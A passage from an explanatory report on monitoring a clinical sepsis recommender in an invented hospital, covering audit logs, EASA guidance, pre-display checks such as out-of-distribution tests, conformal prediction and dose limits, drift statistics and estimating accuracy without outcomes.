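Even a metric's name can be misleading. AESIA's guide describes a staff promotion system with "96% accuracy", meaning that 96 of every 100 employees the system recommended for promotion were good choices. AESIA notes that this figure ignores errors among the employees who were not promoted. The figure is a positive predictive value, whereas elsewhere the guide defines accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct. The hospital should therefore record the formula for each indicator next to its limit.

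### What each record must hold

EASA gives three reasons to keep records of an AI system in use. The deployer needs the records to check that people are using the system safely, the developer to check that it behaves as expected, and investigators to reconstruct an accident. For the sepsis recommender, one record per prediction could serve all three purposes if it held the following.

| Field | What it holds | What the hospital can't do without it |
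|---|---|---|
| Inputs as seen | The values the model used, including defaults for blanks | Rerun the case, or tell bad data from a bad model |
| Version | The model, its settings and the alert threshold | Compare performance before and after an update |
| Output | Every score, including those too low for an alert | Calculate sensitivity at any other threshold |
| Display | What appeared, where, and whether anyone opened it | Tell an alert that staff ignored from one they never saw |
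| User action | Whether the user followed or overrode the recommendation, and why | Measure how staff respond |
| Outcome | The later diagnosis and the definition behind it | Calculate sensitivity, positive predictive value or calibration |
| Times | When each of these events happened | Tell whether an alert came before treatment or after it |

The audit log has to include a copy of the inputs the model received, or at least a way to recover them, because people correct patient records afterwards. Suppose a laboratory reports a wrong blood result at 9:00 and corrects it at noon. An engineer who looks at the patient's record the next day finds the right value and may conclude that the model made a mistake at 9:00, when it responded correctly to bad data. If a recommender sends questions to a supplier's language model, the log has to include the full text of each question and answer, since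 asking again may produce a different answer.

EASA wants recording to start automatically before or when the system starts operating. The records should let an analyst reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs during an unexpected event and, as far as possible, before it. To investigate an accident, the analyst also needs to see where communication between user and system broke down, which may require images of what the user did at the workstation. EASA adds that people entitled to the data need tools to turn it into a readable form. A hospital that buys a recommender should make sure it will have these tools before signing the contract, because a log that only the supplier can read is little use for an independent check.

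### Linking outcomes to recommendations

The outcome is often the hardest field to fill. The software can store the other fields within seconds or minutes, but the diagnosis may come weeks later from a laboratory, a billing department or another hospital, which may use different patient numbers. Even when the hospital finds the right patient, it has to decide which of the many scores from that stay to judge against the diagnosis. The outcome may also belong to an organisation that has no duty to share it.

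Missing outcomes can make an indicator useless. Suppose ten of the month's 100 septic patients moved to another hospital before anyone confirmed their diagnosis. Among the 90 with known outcomes, the recommender flagged 72 in time, a sensitivity of 80%. The true figure could be anywhere from 72%, if it missed all ten transferred patients, to 82%, if it flagged them all in time, so the hospital can't tell whether sensitivity is above the 75% limit. The transferred patients may also be sicker than the rest, so the hospital can't safely assume that they resemble the other 90.

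Storage rules can break the link as well. A hospital that deletes its scores before the diagnoses arrive can't match the two.

The problem also arises outside medicine. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, reports that the right answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers track changes in its inputs and outputs instead. AESIA accordingly assigns error rates to periodic reviews where continuous monitoring cannot supply them. The hospital could check its data feeds every hour and calculate sensitivity once a quarter.

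### Aviation's objectives for systems in service

EASA's objectives for AI build on duties that aviation law already imposes. Aircraft manufacturers must collect and investigate in-service data and report potentially unsafe conditions. Air traffic service providers must specify in advance how they will monitor whether a changed system still meets its safety criteria.

Under Issue 02, the developer of an AI system should decide which data to record to detect potential problems and check whether design assumptions still hold, such as the assumed range of operating conditions. The developer should also build the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence level stay within specified bounds, and should record the results.

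EASA expects developers to repeat the initial safety analysis with data from service to check whether the safety margin is shrinking. The hospital would replace its estimates of how staff behave with the past year's measurements and recalculate the limit. If staff now treat only 85% of flagged patients in time, the limit rises from 75% to 86%, and the recommender no longer meets it.

None of this AI guidance is binding yet. Issue 02 describes itself as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Outside aircraft design, it leaves the method for setting metrics and limits to guidance that EASA has yet to develop. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it presents as detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second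 proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems. The agency took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, it still described both documents as proposals (EASA, 2026).

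Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the framework prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI. This proposed restriction would simplify monitoring. A model that can't learn in service changes only when someone installs an update, so recording the version number is enough to identify it.

### Setting a baseline with silent running

The hospital needs to know how the recommender normally performs on its own patients before it can tell whether a limit is realistic. It can establish this baseline through silent running, in which it stores every score for some months without showing staff the alerts, so the alerts can't distort the results by changing treatment or testing. The hospital adds the outcomes later and calculates the sensitivity within two hours, the number of alerts that staff would have received each day, the share of patients with missing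 data, and the ordinary variation from month to month.

A silent run has to be longer than many hospitals would like. To estimate a sensitivity of about 76% to within three percentage points, the invented hospital needs data from roughly 780 septic patients, which takes eight months to collect. In that time it would see only 80 septic patients on chemotherapy, so its sensitivity estimate for them could be off by about nine points. The run would also miss four months of the year.

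The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if someone checking the silent scores sees a very high one for a patient nobody is treating. Intervening makes the baseline slightly less clean, but leaving the patient untreated to protect the data would be hard to justify.

Silent running can't show how staff will respond to alerts, so the hospital can't use it to measure the 90% in step 3, on which the limit heavily depends. It can also overstate how often nurses will catch the patients the recommender misses. During a silent run, nurses still screen everyone by hand and may notice half of those patients in time. After launch they may come to rely on the software and notice only 30%, which would raise the limit to 83%, above the 76% the recommender achieves. A limit based on silent running is therefore provisional. The hospital can switch on alerts in one or two wards first, measure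 what staff do there, and recalculate the limit before extending alerts to the other wards.

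## Checking each recommendation before it is shown

The invented hospital needs months of diagnoses to learn whether its recommender still catches 75% of septic patients in time. A wrong recommendation can injure someone within hours, so the hospital can also have software check each recommendation before it reaches the screen. The software looks for signs that a recommendation is unreliable or dangerous, because it has no correct answer to compare it with. It then shows the recommendation, shows it with a warning, withholds it, or hands the case to a person or a simpler rule.

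Suppose that at 9:00 the recommender is about to score a patient with a heart rate of 115 beats a minute and a temperature of 35.8°C.

### Valid and complete inputs

The software first uses fixed rules to check whether the patient's data are usable, including the values, their units, the time of each measurement and the patient's identity. A reading of 98.6 in a field for degrees Celsius can't be a living patient's temperature and is probably in Fahrenheit. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list a mix-up between these two scales among the faults that can give a model data unlike its training data. The limits have to be wide, because very sick people have extreme measurements. A rule that rejected every temperature below 36°C would reject the 9:00 patient's real reading.

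The check for missing data has to run before the software fills in blanks, because afterwards the record of a patient whose oxygen reading was lost looks the same as that of a patient breathing room air. The hospital might refuse to score a patient who has no blood count, and show the score with a warning if the count is more than 12 hours old.

*RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for AI safety in radiology, suggests checking that each scan is of the right type and body part, with suitable scanner settings and image quality. If a scan fails, the software notifies a technician, who can correct the problem. Checks like these will not catch a plausible blood result that belongs to another patient.

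### Resemblance to earlier patients

Valid data can still describe a patient unlike any the model learned from. Researchers call the search for such cases out-of-distribution detection. One common test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a patient is from the average patient in the training data while allowing for measurements that usually rise and fall together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

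Here x is the list of the new patient's measurements, μ is the list of averages in the training data, and Σ is a table of how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. With only two measurements, the formula becomes:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

where a and b are the distances of the two measurements from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them.

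Suppose heart rate in the training data averaged 85 with a standard deviation of 15, temperature averaged 37.0°C with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the correlation between them was 0.6, because fever usually speeds up the heart. The 9:00 patient's heart rate is two standard deviations above average and their temperature is two below, so D² is (4 + 4.8 + 4) ÷ 0.64 = 20. A feverish patient with the same heart rate and a temperature of 38.2°C is as far from each average, but D² is only (4 − 4.8 + 4) ÷ 0.64 = 5. If the measurements follow a bell curve, about 1% of training patients have a D² above 9.2. A hospital using 9.2 as its threshold would flag the 9:00 patient and pass the feverish one.

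Here the hospital would do better to show the score with a warning and ask a nurse to examine the patient than to withhold the score. A low temperature with a racing heart can be a sign of severe sepsis, so the test has flagged a patient who may need urgent attention.

Tests for unfamiliar patients work well when those patients differ greatly from the familiar ones. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, compared 24 such tests on two public collections of intensive-care records. A detector that learns to compress and rebuild familiar records had AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.998 when distinguishing patients in one collection from patients in the other. Its AUROCs fell to 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing, when the familiar patients were those over 70 and the unfamiliar ones were younger patients from the same collection. Tests on medical images have a similar limitation.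 According to *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), tests based on the Mahalanobis distance tend to detect changes of context well but changes in the image's content poorly.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that checks each patient's record before giving a score. It condenses the record into a short list of numbers and compares it with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. For each group, it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If that share is 5% or less for both groups, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score.

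When Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on data from two US health systems, it rejected 14% to 25% of its hourly predictions. Rejection was less common in the hours when a patient was septic, at 6.5% to 9.9% in emergency departments and 12.4% to 13.9% in intensive care. Typically, about 1% of septic patients had every prediction in that period rejected. But the researchers concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat a patient labelled indeterminate differently from one with a low score. COMPOSER also still produced many false alerts despite rejecting unfamiliar patients. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, which followed COMPOSER in live use, cites a positive predictive value of 20.1% at the chosen threshold, or about four false alerts for every true one.

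### The model's own uncertainty

Many models attach a probability to each answer, and the simplest check withholds any answer whose probability is too low. This check relies on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that, on one of their datasets, two of the three types of neural network were more confident about unfamiliar patients than familiar ones, so some tests based on confidence did worse than guessing at telling the two groups apart.

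A language model may not supply a usable probability. The hospital could instead ask it the same question five times and withhold the recommendation unless the answers agree. Cardoso and colleagues suggest a related check, which gives the same case to several independent models. Neither method will catch a mistake that all the answers share.

An uncertain case can also go to another system. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a language-model tool assesses patients whose COMPOSER scores fall in an uncertain range. It considers 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis.

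Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses. Suppose the hospital has a second recommender that classifies patients as having a bacterial infection, a viral infection or no infection. The hospital wants the set to contain the right answer 80% of the time. The simplest version of conformal prediction has three steps.

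1. Take some calibration cases, which are past cases with known answers that played no part in training. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.80, rounded up.
3. For a new patient, keep every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

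With nine calibration cases, the scores might be 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30, 0.42, 0.65 and 0.91. The position is 10 × 0.80 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.65, and the software keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.35. If the model gives the 9:00 patient probabilities of 0.47 for bacterial infection, 0.12 for viral infection and 0.41 for no infection, the set is "bacterial infection or no infection", and a doctor has to decide between them. If a patient's probability of bacterial infection is 0.82, the set contains only that answer.

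The method works because of where the new patient's score would rank. If the new patient is like the nine calibration patients, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It falls in the lowest eight places 80% of the time, and in those cases the set contains the right answer. In general, for a chosen error rate α:

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

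The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad one will produce large sets. But it requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. In practice, new patients have to come from the same mix as the calibration patients. A hospital would also want hundreds of calibration cases, because with only nine the actual rate could be far from 80%.

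The guarantee is an average over all patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested it on images of seven skin conditions. The sets met the overall target, but they contained the right answer more often than the target for harmless moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma. The researchers also warn that the method offers little when only two answers are possible, such as sepsis and no sepsis. A system could meet a 90% target by returning both answers for 90% of patients and a single answer for the other 10%, even if every one of those single answers was wrong.

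The guarantee no longer holds when new data differ from the data used for calibration. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. On images from two other clinics, the prediction sets contained the correct label less often than their target required. Changing only the proportion of images with tumours also broke the guarantee. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored it there, but a hospital would have to repeat that work after every such change.

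Users may not notice the failure. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect kidney disease using data from 400 patients at a hospital in India. Each model returned a set of possible answers for each patient, and the sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 80% to 98% of the time for held-out patients from the same hospital, but only 21% to 25% of the time for 97 patients from Boston. One model returned exactly one answer for every Boston patient, which gave no sign of doubt, but it was right for only 24% of them. Another returned an empty set for about half the patients, which would at least have warned staff.

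The test was deliberately harsh and very small. The Boston records lacked 7 of the models' 24 inputs, and Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from India. A check for missing data could have stopped these predictions before the conformal prediction step.

A hospital that detects drift across many cases knows that the guarantee is in doubt but may not know how badly it has failed. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how far the share of sets that contained the correct answer had fallen.

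### Limits on the output

The last check compares the suggested action with written rules about what is dangerous for this patient. The hospital can apply these rules using the recommendation and the patient's current state, without knowing how the model reached its answer. It could set a maximum dose for each drug, or a maximum change from the present dose. Festor and colleagues defined four dangerous dosing scenarios for the AI Clinician, and a developer could turn each into a rule.

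If a recommendation breaks a rule, the software should usually withhold it and leave the decision to a doctor. Lowering an excessive dose to the permitted maximum can hide a fault. For example, if a unit error makes a recommender suggest ten times the maximum, the maximum may still be far too much for that patient, but it would look like ordinary advice on the screen.

A rule can also trigger an alert when the model fails to. Suppose the 9:00 patient has very low blood pressure and a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The hospital could require an alert for any patient with both, however low the model's score. This simpler rule would catch fewer patients than the model, but it would keep working if the model's scores became meaningless.

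Cardoso and colleagues report that developers seldom build in checks on the output, and suggest that hospitals run these checks on a shared platform for all their AI tools. Some members of the group work for an AI vendor, and their proposal includes no trial of how well such checks perform.

### What happens when a recommendation is withheld

Developers often assume that a doctor who gets no recommendation will decide as well as if the software did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians. Each read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They read the first three cases without AI. In the other six, one group saw all the model's predictions, while the other saw a message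 that the model "defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction. The figures below cover the decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong or the software would have withheld it.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

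Withholding wrong predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this. The effect was much smaller among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, but the study was too small to test that difference.

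This was an online survey, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients. The software also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, an advantage it would not have in practice. A real check would let some wrong predictions through and withhold more of the correct ones.

It is therefore risky for the sepsis recommender to show nothing when it withholds a score. A message such as "No score: blood count missing. Screen this patient by hand" tells the nurse what to do next. Cardoso and colleagues add that the software should assign each withheld case to a suitable clinician, record the reason, and track how much extra work these cases create.

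### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured what several checks achieve together. Their model finds the runway in images from an aircraft that is coming in to land. They define three kinds of monitor by what each should detect:

- An operational design domain monitor detects conditions the system was not designed for. In the experiment, it checked the aircraft's position and angle against fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach.
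- An out-of-distribution monitor detects inputs unlike the training data. It measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected extreme values.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor detects signs that the model is making a mistake, whether or not the input is familiar. It compared values inside the model with those from correct detections in training.

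The researchers trained the model on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an output as wrong if the model missed the runway, marked something else as a runway, or drew a box that overlapped too little with the runway's true position. They then calculated three shares of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images on which the monitor rejected a wrong output, residual hazard is the share on which it accepted a wrong output, and availability cost is the share on which it rejected a correct output.

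| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operational design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors stopped nearly half of the wrong outputs, and each caught errors that the others missed. But they rejected 40.8% of all images, and about three-quarters of the rejected outputs were correct. Among the outputs they accepted, 17.7% were still wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The monitors stopped wrong outputs on 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have stopped them on 8.2%, which is not much less. The out-of-model-scope monitor did best against random rejection, stopping wrong outputs on 4.0% of all images, compared with 2.1% for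 random rejection at the same rate.

The order changed when the researchers damaged the images with blur, fog, noise or altered brightness. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor appropriately rejected every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor lowered the error rate by only 4.7 percentage points. Dario and colleagues recommend checking the input first and the model's behaviour afterwards. They also conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

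### Harm avoided and advice lost

With the lightest noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every wrong output, but it also rejected nearly all the correct ones. The model was still right on 68.1% of the images, yet the monitor accepted a correct output for only 0.2% of all images, so switching off the model would have been almost as useful. Reporting only the detection rate would make the monitor look perfect.

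In a hospital, the harm from withholding good advice depends on what replaces it. Suppose a check withholds 8 of the month's 76 timely alerts about septic patients. Sensitivity within two hours falls from 76% to 68%, below the limit of 75%. If staff notice half of those eight patients unaided, as the hospital assumed when it set the limit, about three more septic patients a month get antibiotics late. If a nurse instead examines every patient whose result is withheld immediately, and treatment follows as reliably as it does after an alert, no treatment is delayed further. But if the check rejected results at the same rate across all 2,000 patients, nurses would have to do about 200 examinations a month, as many as the alerts themselves require.

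The hospital has to weigh the drawbacks of wrongly withholding a recommendation against the harm that showing a wrong one could do. A false sepsis alert may lead to an unnecessary examination or course of antibiotics, whereas a tenfold overdose could kill the patient. The hospital can therefore reasonably accept many more wrongly withheld recommendations from a check on extreme doses than from a check on sepsis alerts.

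### Errors that pass every check

The main objection to these checks is that they can all miss the most worrying errors. For example, one of the hospital's chemotherapy patients may have an infection but a normal white blood cell count. The measurements are valid, complete and similar to those of thousands of healthy patients. The model gives a low score with high confidence, and there is no dose to compare with a limit. There will also be no rule for this hazard unless someone foresaw it.

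Better statistics may not make these checks reliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors test whether an input produces unusual values inside the model or an unconfident answer, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar case that produces ordinary values and a confident answer will pass. Even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would miss mistakes on familiar ones and reject some unfamiliar cases that the model handles well.

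Defenders of fixed rules can accept all this and still argue for blocking known dangerous actions. A maximum-dose rule blocks a tenfold overdose whether the cause is a unit error, a faulty update or a language model's odd answer. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify rule-based monitors. The hospital can also run a proposed rule on last year's recommendations and count how many good ones it would have blocked.

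This reply justifies the rules but doesn't answer the objection about confident errors. Suitable tests could support a claim in a safety case that no dose above the limit reaches the screen, but not that the doses below the limit are right.

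## Detecting change before outcomes are known

A change can affect every patient in the hypothetical hospital without making any one of them look unusual. Suppose new monitors read slightly high, raising the average recorded heart rate from 85 beats a minute to 90. A check on a single patient would not flag a reading of 90, because it is ordinary. But with 2,000 patients a month, chance would rarely move the monthly average by more than one beat a minute, so a rise of five almost certainly has another cause.

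The hospital can't immediately check whether the recommender still catches septic patients in time, because some diagnoses take weeks to arrive and others never do. Without those diagnoses, the hospital can monitor only the data going into the recommender and the scores coming out.

### The population stability index

Lenders use the population stability index to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit-scoring model. A hospital can use it for patients in the same way. It divides the scores into bands, and compares each band's share of patients in an earlier period with its share now:

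PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so changes in different bands can't cancel out, and the index is 0 only if every share stays the same.

In this example the recommender raises an alert for patients in the medium and high bands.

| Score band | Old share | New share | Patients a month, old and new | Contribution to the index |
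|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 85% | 1,800 and 1,700 | 0.0029 |
| Medium | 8% | 11% | 160 and 220 | 0.0096 |
| High | 2% | 4% | 40 and 80 | 0.0139 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.026 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed. The index here is about a quarter of that, yet monthly alerts have risen from 200 to 300, and twice as many patients are in the top band. Each band's contribution to the index depends on how much its share of all patients changed, and the high bands' shares changed little because few patients have high scores. With only two bands, alert and no alert, the index would not reach 0.1 until monthly alerts rose to about 425.

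The hospital would do better to calculate the index for past months in which nothing was wrong and set its own limit based on how much the index usually varies. It should also track the number of alerts directly, because nurses have to deal with them.

The index can't show why the scores rose. A bad influenza season may have brought in sicker patients, in which case many of the extra alerts could be correct. Or the laboratory's new analyser may read high, in which case most of them could be false.

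### Testing whether two groups differ

Unlike the index, a two-sample test takes into account how many patients are in each group. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both groups came from the same population. The chi-square test is the usual choice for shares in bands. For the shares in the table, the index is 0.026 regardless of the number of patients, but the p-value changes. If the hospital compares two months with 2,000 patients each, the p-value is about three in a million. On a ward with 100 patients a month, it is about one half, so the difference could easily be chance.

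For a measurement such as temperature, the hospital can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which does not require grouping values into bands. For every possible temperature, the test compares the share of earlier patients at or below that value with the share of new patients, and takes the largest gap. If 30% of last year's patients and 38% of this month's had a temperature of 36.5°C or lower, the gap at that temperature is eight percentage points.

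A computer can also find a p-value by shuffling the data. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare 200 reference X-rays with 200 new ones. They measured the difference between the groups, then pooled all 400 images, split them at random into two groups of 200 and measured the difference again. They did this shuffle 999 times. The p-value was (1 + b) ÷ 1,000, where b is the number of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. If b was 4, for example, the p-value was 0.005.

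Tests on one measurement at a time can miss a change in how measurements combine. Heart rate and temperature might each look normal across the month although they no longer rise together. A classifier that learns to tell old data from new can detect this:

1. Label each record from the reference period "old" and each record from this month "new".
2. Train a model on half of the records to predict the label.
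3. Test it on the other half.

If the two groups are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 2,000 records in the test half, chance would usually keep its score between 48% and 52%, so a score of 55% would be strong evidence of a difference, even though the groups would still overlap heavily. Engineers can check which measurements the classifier relied on. Before training it, they have to remove dates, record numbers and software versions, because it could use any of these to separate the groups perfectly.

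### Missed changes and false alarms

A test on too few patients will miss real changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied this with 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. They compared a representative set of images with a second set to which they had added images of men. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below the usual cut-off of 0.05 once the added images made up 40% of the second set. The invented hospital would need two months to see 4,000 patients.

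Changes were harder to detect in some groups of patients than in others. The test detected a change when Kore and colleagues added enough patients aged 18 to 35 to make up 5% of the second set, but with patients aged 65 and over, the added patients had to make up 30%. Part of the reason may be that young adults were originally only 6% of patients, so adding a few changed their share a lot. But the researchers found this explanation failed for inpatients and outpatients, and they could not say what caused the differences. The difficulty with older patients matters for sepsis because many sepsis patients are old.

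Running too many tests causes false alarms. If the recommender uses 30 measurements and the hospital tests each one every week with a cut-off of 0.05, it can expect about 78 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Dividing the cut-off by 30, known as the Bonferroni correction, reduces this to two or three, but a real change must then be larger, or last longer, to cause an alarm.

Luis and colleagues monitored two chest X-ray tools using separate charts for each finding, one for reporting it too often and one for too rarely. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Four charts raised an alarm. One tool was reporting a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, and the other was reporting more masses in the middle of the chest. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some of these alarms may be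 due to chance.

The choice of threshold can also largely determine the number of alarms in advance. The same platform flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, but its threshold was close to the level that a tenth of the images would exceed, so it would have flagged a similar share of almost any batch. Most of the flagged images did have quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient, which is more informative than the number flagged.

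### Does a change in the data mean worse recommendations?

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) tried to build a single index that would fall when a model's accuracy fell. Their model looked for ten types of finding on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, and they replayed the hospital's 2014 images in date order. For each day, they compared the last 30 days of images with images from 2013. They compared the information stored with each image (such as the patient's age and the machine's manufacturer), a short numerical summary of the image, and the model's scores. They then added up the results, giving more weight to comparisons that had closely followed the model's AUROC on earlier images.

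The model was trained on front-view chest X-rays. Its AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 when the researchers added side views to the data stream, and to about 0.75 when they removed the front views. The index dropped both times. It also dropped sharply when they added three pediatric X-rays for every original one, although the model's accuracy fell less.

These were drastic changes, and a hospital might notice without any statistics that its model was receiving only side views. The AUROC did not visibly fall on the unaltered images, so the study had no natural deterioration to detect. The weights also depend on earlier images with known answers, including some difficult ones that Soin and colleagues chose to represent poor performance.

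Kore and colleagues studied a natural change, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. Their monitor combined a summary of the images with the model's outputs, and it detected the change after some delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, stayed about the same. The model may have recognised those findings just as well in patients with COVID-19, or a fall for one finding may not have shown in the average. The ground truth also came from software that read the radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too, so its mistakes may hide a real loss of accuracy.

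They conclude that hospitals should monitor their data as well as accuracy, since accuracy may not reveal that the patient population has changed. But an alarm about the data may not mean that anyone is getting worse recommendations.

Badea and colleagues tested X-ray models that condense an image into 1,024 numbers and then calculate their outputs from these. Many different sets of numbers lead to the same outputs, so the researchers could change the numbers in ways they knew to be harmless. In six tests, the changes left every output the same to 13 decimal places. A monitor that tracked the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor that tracked the outputs raised none.

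They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating and darkening them, and ran two models on each version. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 or 0), so a higher score is worse. The internal monitor's readings predicted the rise in the Brier score no better than assuming an average rise every time. Predictions based on changes in the model's average probability were better, with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for the simple assumption.

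Measuring harm by the loss of AUROC reversed the order. The average probability then did worse than the simple assumption, and the internal monitor did better. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of deterioration would hurt its patients before it chooses what to watch.

The two models were poor, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The researchers used them although they had set a minimum of 0.75. But they later tested two better models, which also gave an internal alarm for every harmless change and no alarm from the outputs.

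### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

An estimate of accuracy would be more useful to the hospital than an alarm that something has changed. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2024) makes the same point, arguing that drift detection does not adequately measure how much a change affects performance.

Confidence-based estimation adds up the model's probabilities. If the 200 alerts in a month have an average probability of 0.40, about 80 should be correct. If the other 1,800 patients have an average of 0.011, the recommender has missed about 20 cases. These counts give an estimated positive predictive value of 40% and sensitivity of 80% before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis.

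In the month with 300 alerts, the average probability might be 0.38 for the patients with alerts and 0.012 for the other 1,700. The estimate would then be 114 correct alerts and 20 missed cases, a sensitivity of 85%. This could happen because more patients had sepsis and the recommender was finding them, or because an analyser was reading high and the model gave the affected patients the same high probabilities as if they were ill. If the analyser was the cause, the estimate would still be 114 even if only 80 alerts were correct.

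This method therefore needs good calibration. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested it and several others on three large public collections of chest X-rays. They trained models on each collection to detect three conditions, then estimated each model's performance on new images from the same collection and on images from the other two. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the same collection and about 5 points on the others. For positive predictive value, confidence-based estimation failed badly, which the researchers think was due to poor calibration. Calibration was often the first to drift in the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, so the estimates may become unreliable as a system drifts, which is when the hospital needs them.

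A model that is well calibrated on familiar patients can also be overconfident about unfamiliar ones. According to *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023), a model's probabilities can reflect overlap between two groups, such as septic and non-septic patients with similar measurements. They are much worse at reflecting that a type of input was absent from the training data.

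#### Reweighting past cases

If the mix of patients changes, the hospital can reweight old cases whose outcomes it knows. Suppose 10% of last year's patients were over 80, compared with 20% this month. Each old record of a patient over 80 then gets a weight of 2, and each of the others gets a weight of about 0.89. If the recommender was right for 85% of the over-80s and 95% of the rest, its estimated accuracy falls from 94% to 93%.

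*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* introduced PAPE, which combines the two ideas by using such weights to recalibrate the model's probabilities for the new patients and then adding them up. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, reports a comparison on more than 900 combinations of dataset and model, all using US census data. PAPE gave the best estimates for each of three performance measures. However, census records are very different from intensive care data, and the comparison appears to be by PAPE's developers. Reweighting also can't help with types of patient who are missing from the old records.

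#### Thresholds

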